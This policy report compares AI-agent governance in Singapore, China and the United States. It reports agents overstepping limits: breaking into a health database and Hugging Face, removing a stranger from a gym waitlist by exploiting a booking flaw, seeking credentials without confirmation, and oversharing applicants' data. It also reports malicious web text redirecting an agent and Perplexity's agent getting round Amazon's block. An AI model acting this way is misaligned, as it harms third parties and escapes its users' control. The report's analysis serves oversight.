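The scheme is simple enough for other companies to copy, but Dayos puts access requests in the top row, treating them as fully reversible. A company can withdraw access that an agent wrongly granted, but by then someone may have read confidential files. The user who confirms the agent's proposal is also probably the person who asked for access, which makes them a poor judge of whether they should have it. A stricter company would put requests for sensitive systems in the middle row.

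### Approvals and automation bias

The second part of the framework covers accountability. Within a company, IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set minimum protections, and users report problems. The company should also set out its suppliers' obligations in contracts and ask for controls such as logs of the agent's tool use. If a supplier cannot provide these controls, the company should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

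IMDA recommends approval triggers for four kinds of situation:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain price.

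An engineer could not tell from Singapore's statements whether the boiler agent needs an approval screen for every order. The list counts payments as irreversible actions, which suggests that the householder should approve the purchase of the fan even if it costs £40. Elsewhere, IMDA describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a preset amount, which would let the boiler agent spend up to £150 without approval. MDDI (2026) took the stricter line in May, telling Parliament that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review.

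The case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, is more precise. These are its default rules:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | None |
| Edit files | Needed, and lasts for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Needed, and can then stand permanently for that project or command |
| Make a network request | Needed |
| Use an external tool | Depends on preset rules to allow, ask or refuse, with an extra check when a new tool server connects |

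CodeBuddy users can loosen the rules for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to passwords. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again even if the user has permanently approved similar ones. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps busy engineers, but an engineer who reads only the explanation is trusting the system they are supposed to be checking.

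This is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system because it has usually been right. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may barely read the next one, so adding approval screens can make people review each request less carefully. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously supervise every agent at scale. It advises companies to keep requests short, state the risk clearly, and sometimes require written reasons for approving or rejecting a high-risk action. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

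IMDA also wants companies to check how well people review agents' proposals. A reviewer who almost never rejects or changes proposals may be approving them automatically, and one who answers within seconds may be tired or overconfident. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. They should make sure that reviewers know the subject, since someone who cannot program, for example, cannot properly review an agent's code.

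These measures are useful but hard to interpret. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its proposals, a perfect reviewer will reject about ten in every 1,000, and a reviewer who misses half the mistakes will reject about five. A company would need thousands of decisions to tell the two apart reliably, and even more as agents improve. Planting a few errors among the proposals would be a more direct test, since the company would know what the reviewer should have caught.

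### Testing, gradual rollout and monitoring

IMDA advises companies to test before launch whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools correctly and handles errors. It recommends checking each step as well as the result. An agent that bought the right boiler fan without checking the manual would pass a test of the result alone, but might buy the wrong one next time. IMDA also recommends repeating the tests, because agents can behave differently when given the same task twice.

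In one of the case studies, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. When filling in applications for social assistance, the agents often included unnecessary personal details. Their logged reasoning sometimes included claims that the details were relevant or that the agent had to use everything it had received. In some other tests, malicious text on a website sent an agent to an address the attacker had chosen.

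In October, IMDA turned this advice into a separate testing guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On the day it released the guide, IMDA also announced the first five testing firms accredited by the AI Verify Foundation, its subsidiary for AI testing. A small company can therefore pay an accredited firm to test its agent, but it is not required to.

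IMDA recommends launching an agent in stages, starting with trained users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the government's technology agency, did this with AI coding agents from October 2025. It first limited them to its own staff, kept them away from critical systems and barred connections to external tool servers. It meanwhile built central logging and a list of approved servers, then began extending access to developers in other agencies.

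Once an agent is running, the company should log its actions and prevent anyone from deleting records of failures. IMDA sets no minimum period for keeping logs, whereas the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months. The company should also decide in advance how to respond to each warning sign. It might leave minor ones for a scheduled review, but if an agent tries to enter a forbidden system, it might stop the agent until someone has investigated.

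IMDA also suggests reviewing later changes to an agent, with a light check for small edits to its instructions, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Companies should be careful about which edits they treat as small, since even a short one can give an agent a new purpose.

### What users need to know

The last part of the framework divides users into two groups. When customers and others deal with a company's agent, the company should tell them that it is an AI, what it may do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training in how to oversee them and in common failures.

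Workday, a business software company, gives its staff factsheets explaining that its internal recruitment agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, likewise leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. In Singapore these measures are good practice, but an EU employer using a similar agent will be legally required to arrange human oversight from December 2027.

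IMDA also asks companies to preserve their employees' skills. If the boiler agent chose every part for two years, the home-repair company might find during an outage that its newer staff had never used a manual to identify a fan. IMDA treats this loss of skills as a business risk, whereas most rules on human oversight are written as if competent people will be available.

### Legal effect

The framework creates no duties or penalties. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. Ignoring it would not break the law, but a company would still be liable under ordinary law for what its agent did.

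Before the framework existed, MDDI (2025) listed some of that law for an MP, including the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. If the home-repair company's agent sent a customer's address to the wrong firm, the company could face action under the Personal Data Protection Act. Once the Workplace Fairness Act takes effect, an employer could breach it if its agent rejected applicants because of their age. Customers may also have claims in contract or negligence. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has separate expectations for financial firms.

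The government has not said how much weight a court should give the framework in a negligence claim. In August, an MP asked what standard of care applies to organisations whose agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework's advice on oversight and risk controls, but did not promise that following it would protect a company from liability.

Individuals may also be liable for their agents' actions, depending on the circumstances and the law involved. In November the government's cyber and digital agencies warned users of personal AI agents that they remain responsible for how they use them, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*. The UK regulators' statements on personal agents put more emphasis on the supplier.

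MPs have repeatedly asked when the guidance will become compulsory. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, but the ministry did not name a trigger. In July, MDDI (2026) said the need for regulation depends on how a technology is used, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It added that sector guidelines might not be "for compliance at the outset" but could inform later policy.

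The pressure increased in the autumn, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database. Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day her colleague Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing rules applied and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). The ministry had told Parliament this in almost identical words a year earlier.

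### Whether voluntary guidance changes behaviour

The available evidence is mostly about participation. More than 60 companies commented on the framework, and over a dozen organisations supplied case studies. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies took part in an earlier pilot for testing AI applications. These figures show that businesses are interested in the work, but not how many follow the advice or whether those that do have fewer accidents.

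The case studies are weak evidence of the framework's influence because companies volunteered them, and a company with a badly controlled agent had little reason to come forward. Some of the practices also predate the framework. GovTech, for example, began its staged rollout three months earlier, so IMDA was partly recording what careful organisations already did. At an industry event described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*, an IBM speaker reported that most of the company's clients in the region were limiting agents' autonomy for now, but they may have done so simply because they distrusted the technology.

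Recording good practice can still help. A company that has never deployed an agent can copy Dayos's three questions in an afternoon, which would teach it much more than a general instruction to manage risk. The framework is also easy to update. IMDA revised it within four months, while the EU needed new legislation to postpone its high-risk rules. In July, Teo told an audience that the errors and risks of agentic AI were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). Detailed legal requirements written in January might have locked in the wrong controls.

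Companies have most reason to follow such advice when a mistake would harm them directly. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees with its IT agent, but would suffer if the agent damaged its systems. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Chee describes an agent in Australia that, when asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. That person had no say in how the agent was set up, and would probably never have sued over a gym class.

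Ordinary liability only partly corrects this, because many harms are too small or too hard to trace for a lawsuit. A sensible compromise would keep most of the framework voluntary but, where agents can seriously harm outsiders, require a few measures such as logging, a named person responsible and a way to stop the agent. These requirements depend little on how the technology develops. They would also give the ministry a better answer to Lim's question than continued monitoring.

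The government could encourage some use of the framework by setting an example. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), GovTech is building an internal register of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them, much as the framework recommends. In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry through which others could check an agent's identity and authority. The government supported the aim but has not committed to building one. IMDA is also exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents.

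### Use outside Singapore

Contributors to the framework include Thai, Malaysian and Australian organisations as well as large American and Chinese technology companies. A multinational that adopts the framework's procedures in Singapore may well use them elsewhere, which could spread common controls without an agreement between governments.

There is much less evidence that other governments have drawn on the framework. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that China, the US and Estonia were also exploring trusted identities and governance for agents, but this does not show that any of them borrowed from Singapore. IMDA adapted its description of agents from the International AI Safety Report and its categories of human involvement from a paper by an American research institute, so similarities with other countries' guidance may come from shared sources.

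The framework is most likely to spread in Southeast Asia. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and will chair ASEAN, the region's association of states, in 2027. Lau said Singapore plans to use that year to strengthen testing in the region, including through international standards and common testing tools for agents. If several ASEAN governments adopted the same tools, a company could reuse its test results in each country whose authorities agreed to accept them.

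## China's policy on intelligent agents

China issued its first national policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026, less than four months after Singapore launched its framework. Three bodies jointly published the policy, titled Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and online content; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes industry and regulates telecoms.

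The Opinions combine regulation with industrial policy. They implement the "AI+" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. That plan aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, new-generation smart devices and similar applications by 2027. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) also lists the risks of giving agents broad autonomy and access: leaks of private data, actions beyond the agent's authority, and loss of control.

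According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the agencies define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition covers a single agent working alone, so it includes the boiler agent. Osmond and Jego complain that other definitions describe software in terms of human faculties, and this one does too. Read literally, it might exclude an agent that keeps no memory. The wording matters little for now because no penalty depends on it.

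### What the three agencies want

Ten of the 38 points deal with safety and governance. Another 19 list uses to promote, from factory scheduling to drafting court documents.

The point on authority, which matters most to a deployer, separates decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For the household, replacing the whole boiler might belong in the first group, paying for a fan in the second and comparing prices in the third. But the agencies don't classify any actual decisions, so a company has to guess where a payment belongs. The agencies also want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions. Users can easily overrule a purchase before the order is placed, but doing so is much harder once a non-returnable part has shipped.

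| Subject | What the agencies want | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agents stay within what the user authorised | A policy goal, with no official list of decisions |
| Identity | Platforms where agents register an identity and declare their capabilities | Technical documents exist, and MIIT expects agents on devices to carry identity codes |
| Behaviour | Built-in limits and traceable actions, possibly using blockchain | Mostly a research goal |
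| Security | Protection against data poisoning, leaks, tampering and unsafe suppliers | Partly binding through cybersecurity and data law |
| Sensitive sectors | Filing with the authorities, testing and product recalls | Depends on other laws and sector rules |
| Office work and entertainment | Self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation | Industry pacts from July and November |

Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, medicine and government to face much stricter filing, testing and auditing than office assistants. That is a reasonable prediction, but the Opinions do not impose these measures themselves and leave regulators to do so under other laws.

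### The legal rank of "opinions"

National law in China has three main levels below the constitution: laws passed by the legislature, administrative regulations from the State Council, and rules from individual ministries. Opinions and notices rank below all three. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, they cannot create penalties, so the CAC cannot fine a company merely for ignoring the Opinions. The Opinions also have no commencement date.

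Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide from August, classifies the Opinions as a policy document and says China had no dedicated rules for agents. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats them as preparation for later rules.

The Opinions still carry more weight than a best-practice guide. They set priorities for the officials who write the binding rules, run the pilot projects and decide how strictly to enforce existing law. A company that needs a licence or a public contract has good reason to follow them.

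China may adopt a comprehensive AI law later. The State Council promised to speed up work on one in a legislative plan published the same day as the Opinions, but no official draft had appeared by August. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted model laws, but two articles in state media argued in April that conditions were not ripe for such a law, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

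### Binding rules that already reach agents

Suppose the home-repair company opens a branch in Shanghai and offers its boiler agent to customers there. It must first find out whether the agent requires a filing with regulators. Legal 500 links the filing regime to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and an agent that orders a fan is unlikely to do either. Reed Smith, however, expects regulators to treat any agent offered to customers or suppliers as a public service that needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. In practice, only companies with a presence in China can file. A cautious company would ask the local cyberspace office before launch.

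If a company uses an agent only internally, China's rules on public generative AI services generally do not apply, but those on data and security do.

| Binding rules | What they mean for the Shanghai branch |
|---|---|
| Generative AI and algorithm rules | File the service where required, prevent unlawful output and handle complaints |
| Content labelling rules, in force since September 2025 | Make sure AI-generated content carries the required visible labels and hidden metadata |
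| Personal Information Protection Law | Tell customers how the agent uses their data, have consent or another legal ground, and assess the risks where required |
| Rules on sending data abroad | Check whether calls to a model hosted overseas need an official assessment, a filed contract or certification |
| Cybersecurity Law and incident rules | Secure the system, prepare an emergency plan and report serious incidents, usually within four hours |

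Agents make the data duties harder to meet. Some operate a computer by taking screenshots, so they can capture information that never appears in their answers. Reed Smith calls this "silent collection". If the boiler agent took a screenshot of an employee's whole screen to find one order, it might send other customers' addresses to the model's supplier. If that supplier's servers were in London, the company would have exported the data.

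The Personal Information Protection Law also has a counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. When an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. If the recruitment agent rejected an applicant in Shanghai, the applicant could therefore object, much as one in Paris could.

Breaches of the AI and algorithm rules carry fines of up to CNY 100,000 (about US$14,700), a small sum for a large company. But the authorities can also shut down the service or revoke a business licence. The data protection law allows fines of up to CNY 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches.

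Courts have begun to settle who pays for harm. In a case about false AI output, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service rather than a product and has no legal personality, so the provider is liable only if it was at fault. The Supreme People's Court takes a similar approach to software. Under the official commentary on its Opinion, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The UK regulators also reject autonomy as an excuse. According to Reed Smith, it is still unclear how to divide a loss among the developer, the model's supplier, the deployer and its employee.

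### Agents built into phones

The most concrete rules for agents came on 6 November, when MIIT published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with pre-installed agents. 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a Chinese business newspaper's report, sets out the main requirements:

- manufacturers must have the agent's compatibility with the device checked during network access testing;
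- the device must undergo a fraud-risk assessment and an advance evaluation of its anti-fraud capabilities;
- agents used on devices should have a unique identity code, based on the national standards for connecting agents;
- manufacturers must report major changes to MIIT and submit the device for testing as required.

A notice ranks no higher than an opinion, but MIIT can enforce this one through the network access licence that State Council regulations already require for phones. If a device fails the tests, MIIT can keep it off the market. Manufacturers therefore have far more reason to comply with this notice than with the May Opinions.

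Manufacturers also need a plan for online upgrades, and the upgrades must go through expert evaluation and consultation before users receive them, according to *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). This review covers changes that a single test before sale would miss, but it could delay an urgent security fix unless MIIT allows exceptions.

The notice also covers agents' access to other companies' apps. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* described how these apps shut out a phone agent that could operate them for a user. MIIT now encourages app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps. A bank can refuse because it fears fraud, but a dominant marketplace can also refuse in order to keep a rival's agent away from its customers. The FCA similarly lets UK banks decide whether to accept payments from agents.

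On the day of MIIT's notice, a Chinese research institute listed agents acting beyond their authority as a risk. It described agents that seek more powerful credentials without the user's confirmation and leave no record of approval, according to 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026). Testing a phone before sale may catch some of this behaviour, but the notice covers only devices and the agents on them, so it does not apply to a company's agent that runs on a server.

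### Standards, pacts and enforcement

In June, China published its first national standard for connecting agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Its seven documents cover how agents identify themselves, describe their capabilities and find one another. The "GB/Z" label marks these documents as technical guidance, not mandatory standards, so Legal 500 goes too far in concluding that companies must now build permission management and traceable decisions into their agents. However, MIIT's notice gives the identity documents more practical force on devices.

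Security guidance grew out of concern about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly early in the year. MIIT issued several warnings, and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted advice on using similar agents at work. The draft advises companies to register each approved agent with its access rights and a responsible person, and to look for agents that employees have installed without permission. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that TC260's practice guides are not binding. TC260 has also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

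The government has also encouraged companies to regulate themselves. In July, Baidu and other internet firms signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader convention covering trust, security and user protection. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that a research institute under MIIT led the group, so the convention is not purely self-regulation.

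Most known enforcement has concerned AI in general. The CAC began a national campaign in April against unfiled services, missing labels and harmful content, and opened a public complaints platform in June.

ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their AI services, Doubao and Qwen, would close their personalised agents on 15 July, the day new rules on AI companions took effect, but this is weaker evidence of agent enforcement than it appears. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported that some users objected because they had grown attached to their agents. Doubao cited a "product adjustment", and one observer also pointed to limited commercial prospects. The companion rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exclude customer service and productivity tools, so the boiler agent would normally fall outside them.

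Tighter rules may follow for online services generally. In July the CAC consulted on a revision of the State Council's main regulation on internet information services that would prohibit providers from operating without approval. A law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) counted agents among the services that have developed since the original regulation of 2000. If the final text covers agents, it would affect far more of them than the phone notice does.

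### Shared controls and different aims

China wants much of what Singapore advises, including limited permissions, user authorisation, traceable actions, security testing and checks on suppliers. The Chinese agencies also worry about agents exploiting children and elderly people, which overlaps with the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age. However, China has not specified most of the controls in enough detail to compare how they would work in practice.

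The Opinions require agents' behaviour to conform to "mainstream societal values", and the binding rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". The home-repair company might therefore have to test whether its boiler agent produces forbidden political statements, which EU and UK law would not require. The 19 promoted uses include "public opinion guidance" and assistance for courts and public security. The EU classes many AI systems for courts and police as high-risk. China also plans to supervise sensitive sectors more closely, but it promotes the use of agents in those sectors in the same document.

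China also differs in its industrial policy, though partly in degree, since the UK and Singapore promote AI too. China has an adoption target and wants agents to work with open-source chips and operating systems. It also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based agent company, after a foreign investment review, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). That decision affects who may own an agent company but doesn't change how deployers must control their agents.

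Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions. OpenAI's July incident weakens this argument, because such limits help only if agents stay within them.

### Whether China alone treats agents as a category

Cullen International's *The rise of AI agents in China* (April 2026) called China the first country to regulate agents specifically. It appeared before the Opinions were issued and three months after Singapore published its agent framework. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but the Opinions do not create penalties either. The European Commission's transparency guidelines also address agents separately, although the AI Act does not define agents.

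A later version of the claim relies on the Opinions themselves. In September, *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement* (Nair, 2026) said that China was "imposing" three tiers of authorisation. Less than three weeks earlier, *The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* (Nair, 2026) had said that China's approval process treated agents merely as generative AI services. The earlier account was closer to the law, because the three tiers were a policy goal and the filing duties came from older rules.

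The November notice partly supports the claim. Of the EU, the UK, Singapore and China, only China includes agent-specific checks in a compulsory licence. But the licence covers devices, and most duties on a company that deploys an agent in China still come from general laws on AI, data and networks.

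## United States law on agents: Congress, the states and the courts

The United States has left most of the law on AI agents to its states and courts, whereas China has a national policy. By 6 December 2026, Congress had passed no statute directed at AI agents. The closest federal provision is a clause in the E-Sign Act of 2000 that stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it. Congress wrote that clause with automated ordering systems in mind.

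Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

President Trump's administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI challenging Colorado's AI law. The administration also wants Congress to replace state rules with a national standard. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must comply with state laws until a court or Congress intervenes.

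The White House has been more willing to regulate the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. It also reports that the administration's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These measures don't cover how the home-repair company should control its boiler agent. Federal advice on controlling agents comes mainly from NIST, whose standards are voluntary, and, for banks, from their supervisors.

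### What the pending bills would change

Three bills on advanced AI were under discussion in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law on what agents do. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the later draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

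The word "unintended" matters because hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. A company in Hugging Face's position can already sue for negligence, but must prove that the developer took too little care. Depending on its final wording, the draft might require the company to prove only what the models did and how much damage they caused.

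This liability would fall on developers, so it would have less effect on a deployer such as the home-repair company. But developers and deployers both contribute to many accidents. Suppose the company gave its agent access to every customer's bookings, and the model then cancelled some of them. If the model's developer had to pay for all the damage, the company would have less reason to restrict the agent's access. Developers could respond with contracts that pass the cost back to deployers, and a small firm would find such terms hard to refuse.

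The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is an older and more conventional bill. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*. Developers would be liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That seems overstated for the reasonable care requirement, which negligence law already imposes. The bill would make a larger change by settling that AI is a product, which the Hangzhou Internet Court in China denied.

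Congress could also override state laws, but recent proposals have become narrower. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that a later draft, the Great American AI Act, would override only state laws that specifically regulate model development, and only for three years. A state law about employers' use of recruitment agents would probably survive. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft is also meant to displace state AI frameworks, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* warns companies not to abandon their state compliance programmes, because many state laws might survive. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

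### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. If the victim sues, the defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. UK regulators take much the same position in their guidance, but AB 316 is a statute that California's judges must apply.

Suppose the home-repair company opens a branch in California. In January its agent postpones a furnace repair near Lake Tahoe to make room for another job, and a pipe freezes and bursts. Under AB 316, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent changed the booking on its own. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that something else burst the pipe, or that nobody could have foreseen the damage. The law does not make the company automatically liable, so the homeowner would still have to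 prove a claim such as negligence.

A company cannot defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy, but it can argue that no reasonable business would have expected an agent to behave that way. In practice, the two defences may differ little. The second should become harder to make as agents' typical failures become better known.

Both states also regulate automated decisions about people. California does so through regulations under its consumer privacy law, which cover businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26.6 million. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed that law and, before it took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189.

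| | California's privacy regulations | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers must comply from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Systems covered | Those that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making | Those that materially influence a decision |
| Decisions covered | Finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare | These areas, plus insurance and essential government services |
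| Before the decision | Notice of the system's purpose and of people's rights | Notice that the deployer is using the system |
| After the decision | An explanation on request | An explanation within 30 days if the decision is unfavourable |
| Role for a person | A right to opt out, with exceptions | A right to ask for human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | State privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general |

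Neither set of rules would cover the boiler agent's purchase of a fan, but they could treat the recruitment agent differently. Suppose the agent ranks applicants and a trained recruiter reads each file before deciding. California's rules would not apply if the recruiter understands the ranking, weighs it against other information and has the authority to reject it. Colorado's could still apply because the ranking influences the decision, so a company recruiting in both states may still have to give the notices Colorado requires.

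California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also require employers to keep records from automated employment decisions for at least four years. The EU AI Act's minimum for deployers' logs is far shorter.

### An order for 1,000 fans

Most of an agent's work involves no significant decision about a person, so older commercial law governs it. Suppose an employee in California tells a purchasing agent to restock 100 boiler fans at $80 each. The agent orders 1,000, raising the bill from $8,000 to $80,000, and the supplier's sales software accepts the order a second later.

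A contract made by AI agents is probably valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. Its definition of an electronic agent covers a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. According to the official comments, such a program is a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw software that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

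UETA gives the company two possible ways to avoid the mistaken order, but neither is certain. If the two businesses had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation message for any order above 500 units, and the supplier had skipped it, the company could cancel the effect of the error. A second rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software, if the software gives them no chance to correct it. That would help an employee who typed an extra zero on the supplier's website, but here the company's own software made the mistake.

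The ordinary law of mistake still applies, so a court may release a party from a contract over a serious one-sided mistake if the other side had reason to know of it and the mistaken party did not bear the risk. If the company had ordered 100 fans every month for three years, a human sales clerk would probably have queried an order for 1,000. A court would find it harder to decide what the supplier had reason to know if only its software processed the order. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. An American court could do the same, or could ask whether a sensible supplier would have programmed a check on unusual orders.

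Even if the contract stands, the company might not lose the full $72,000. If it refused 900 of the fans and the supplier resold them at $70, the supplier could claim $9,000 plus its costs. A supplier with ample stock could argue that it would have made those later sales anyway and instead claim its lost profit of $30 a fan, or $27,000.

The company might then try to recover the money from the firm that built the agent. Agency law helps only by analogy. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user because only a person can be a legal agent. If a human buyer exceeded their instructions and bound the company to a purchase, the company might have a claim against the buyer, but it cannot sue software, which has no money anyway. A negligence claim against the software's provider is also difficult, since courts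 often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses when the two businesses have a contract. The company's remaining option is a claim under that contract. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, say $5,000, the company may recover no more than that, even if faulty software caused the whole error.

American law doesn't require the company to make unusually large orders subject to approval, but this division of the loss gives it a good financial reason to do so.

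### Amazon v. Perplexity

UETA helps when both sides are willing to trade through software, but it has no rule on whether a shop must admit a customer's agent. That is the issue in the best-known American lawsuit over an AI agent.

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. If the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

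Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. It particularly objected that the Assistant did not identify itself. Browsers send websites a short label called a user-agent string, and if the Assistant had used its own label, Amazon could have recognised and blocked it. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the label to evade Amazon.

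On 31 October Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity demanding that it stop (Kaba, 2025), and Amazon sued four days later. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon compared Perplexity to a trespasser who used "code rather than a lockpick", and that Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. Both companies had commercial interests at stake. Amazon had launched its own agents that year, and Perplexity said the lawsuit was meant to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

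Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. Under the CFAA provision it invoked, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals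 court suspended Chesney's injunction before it took practical effect.

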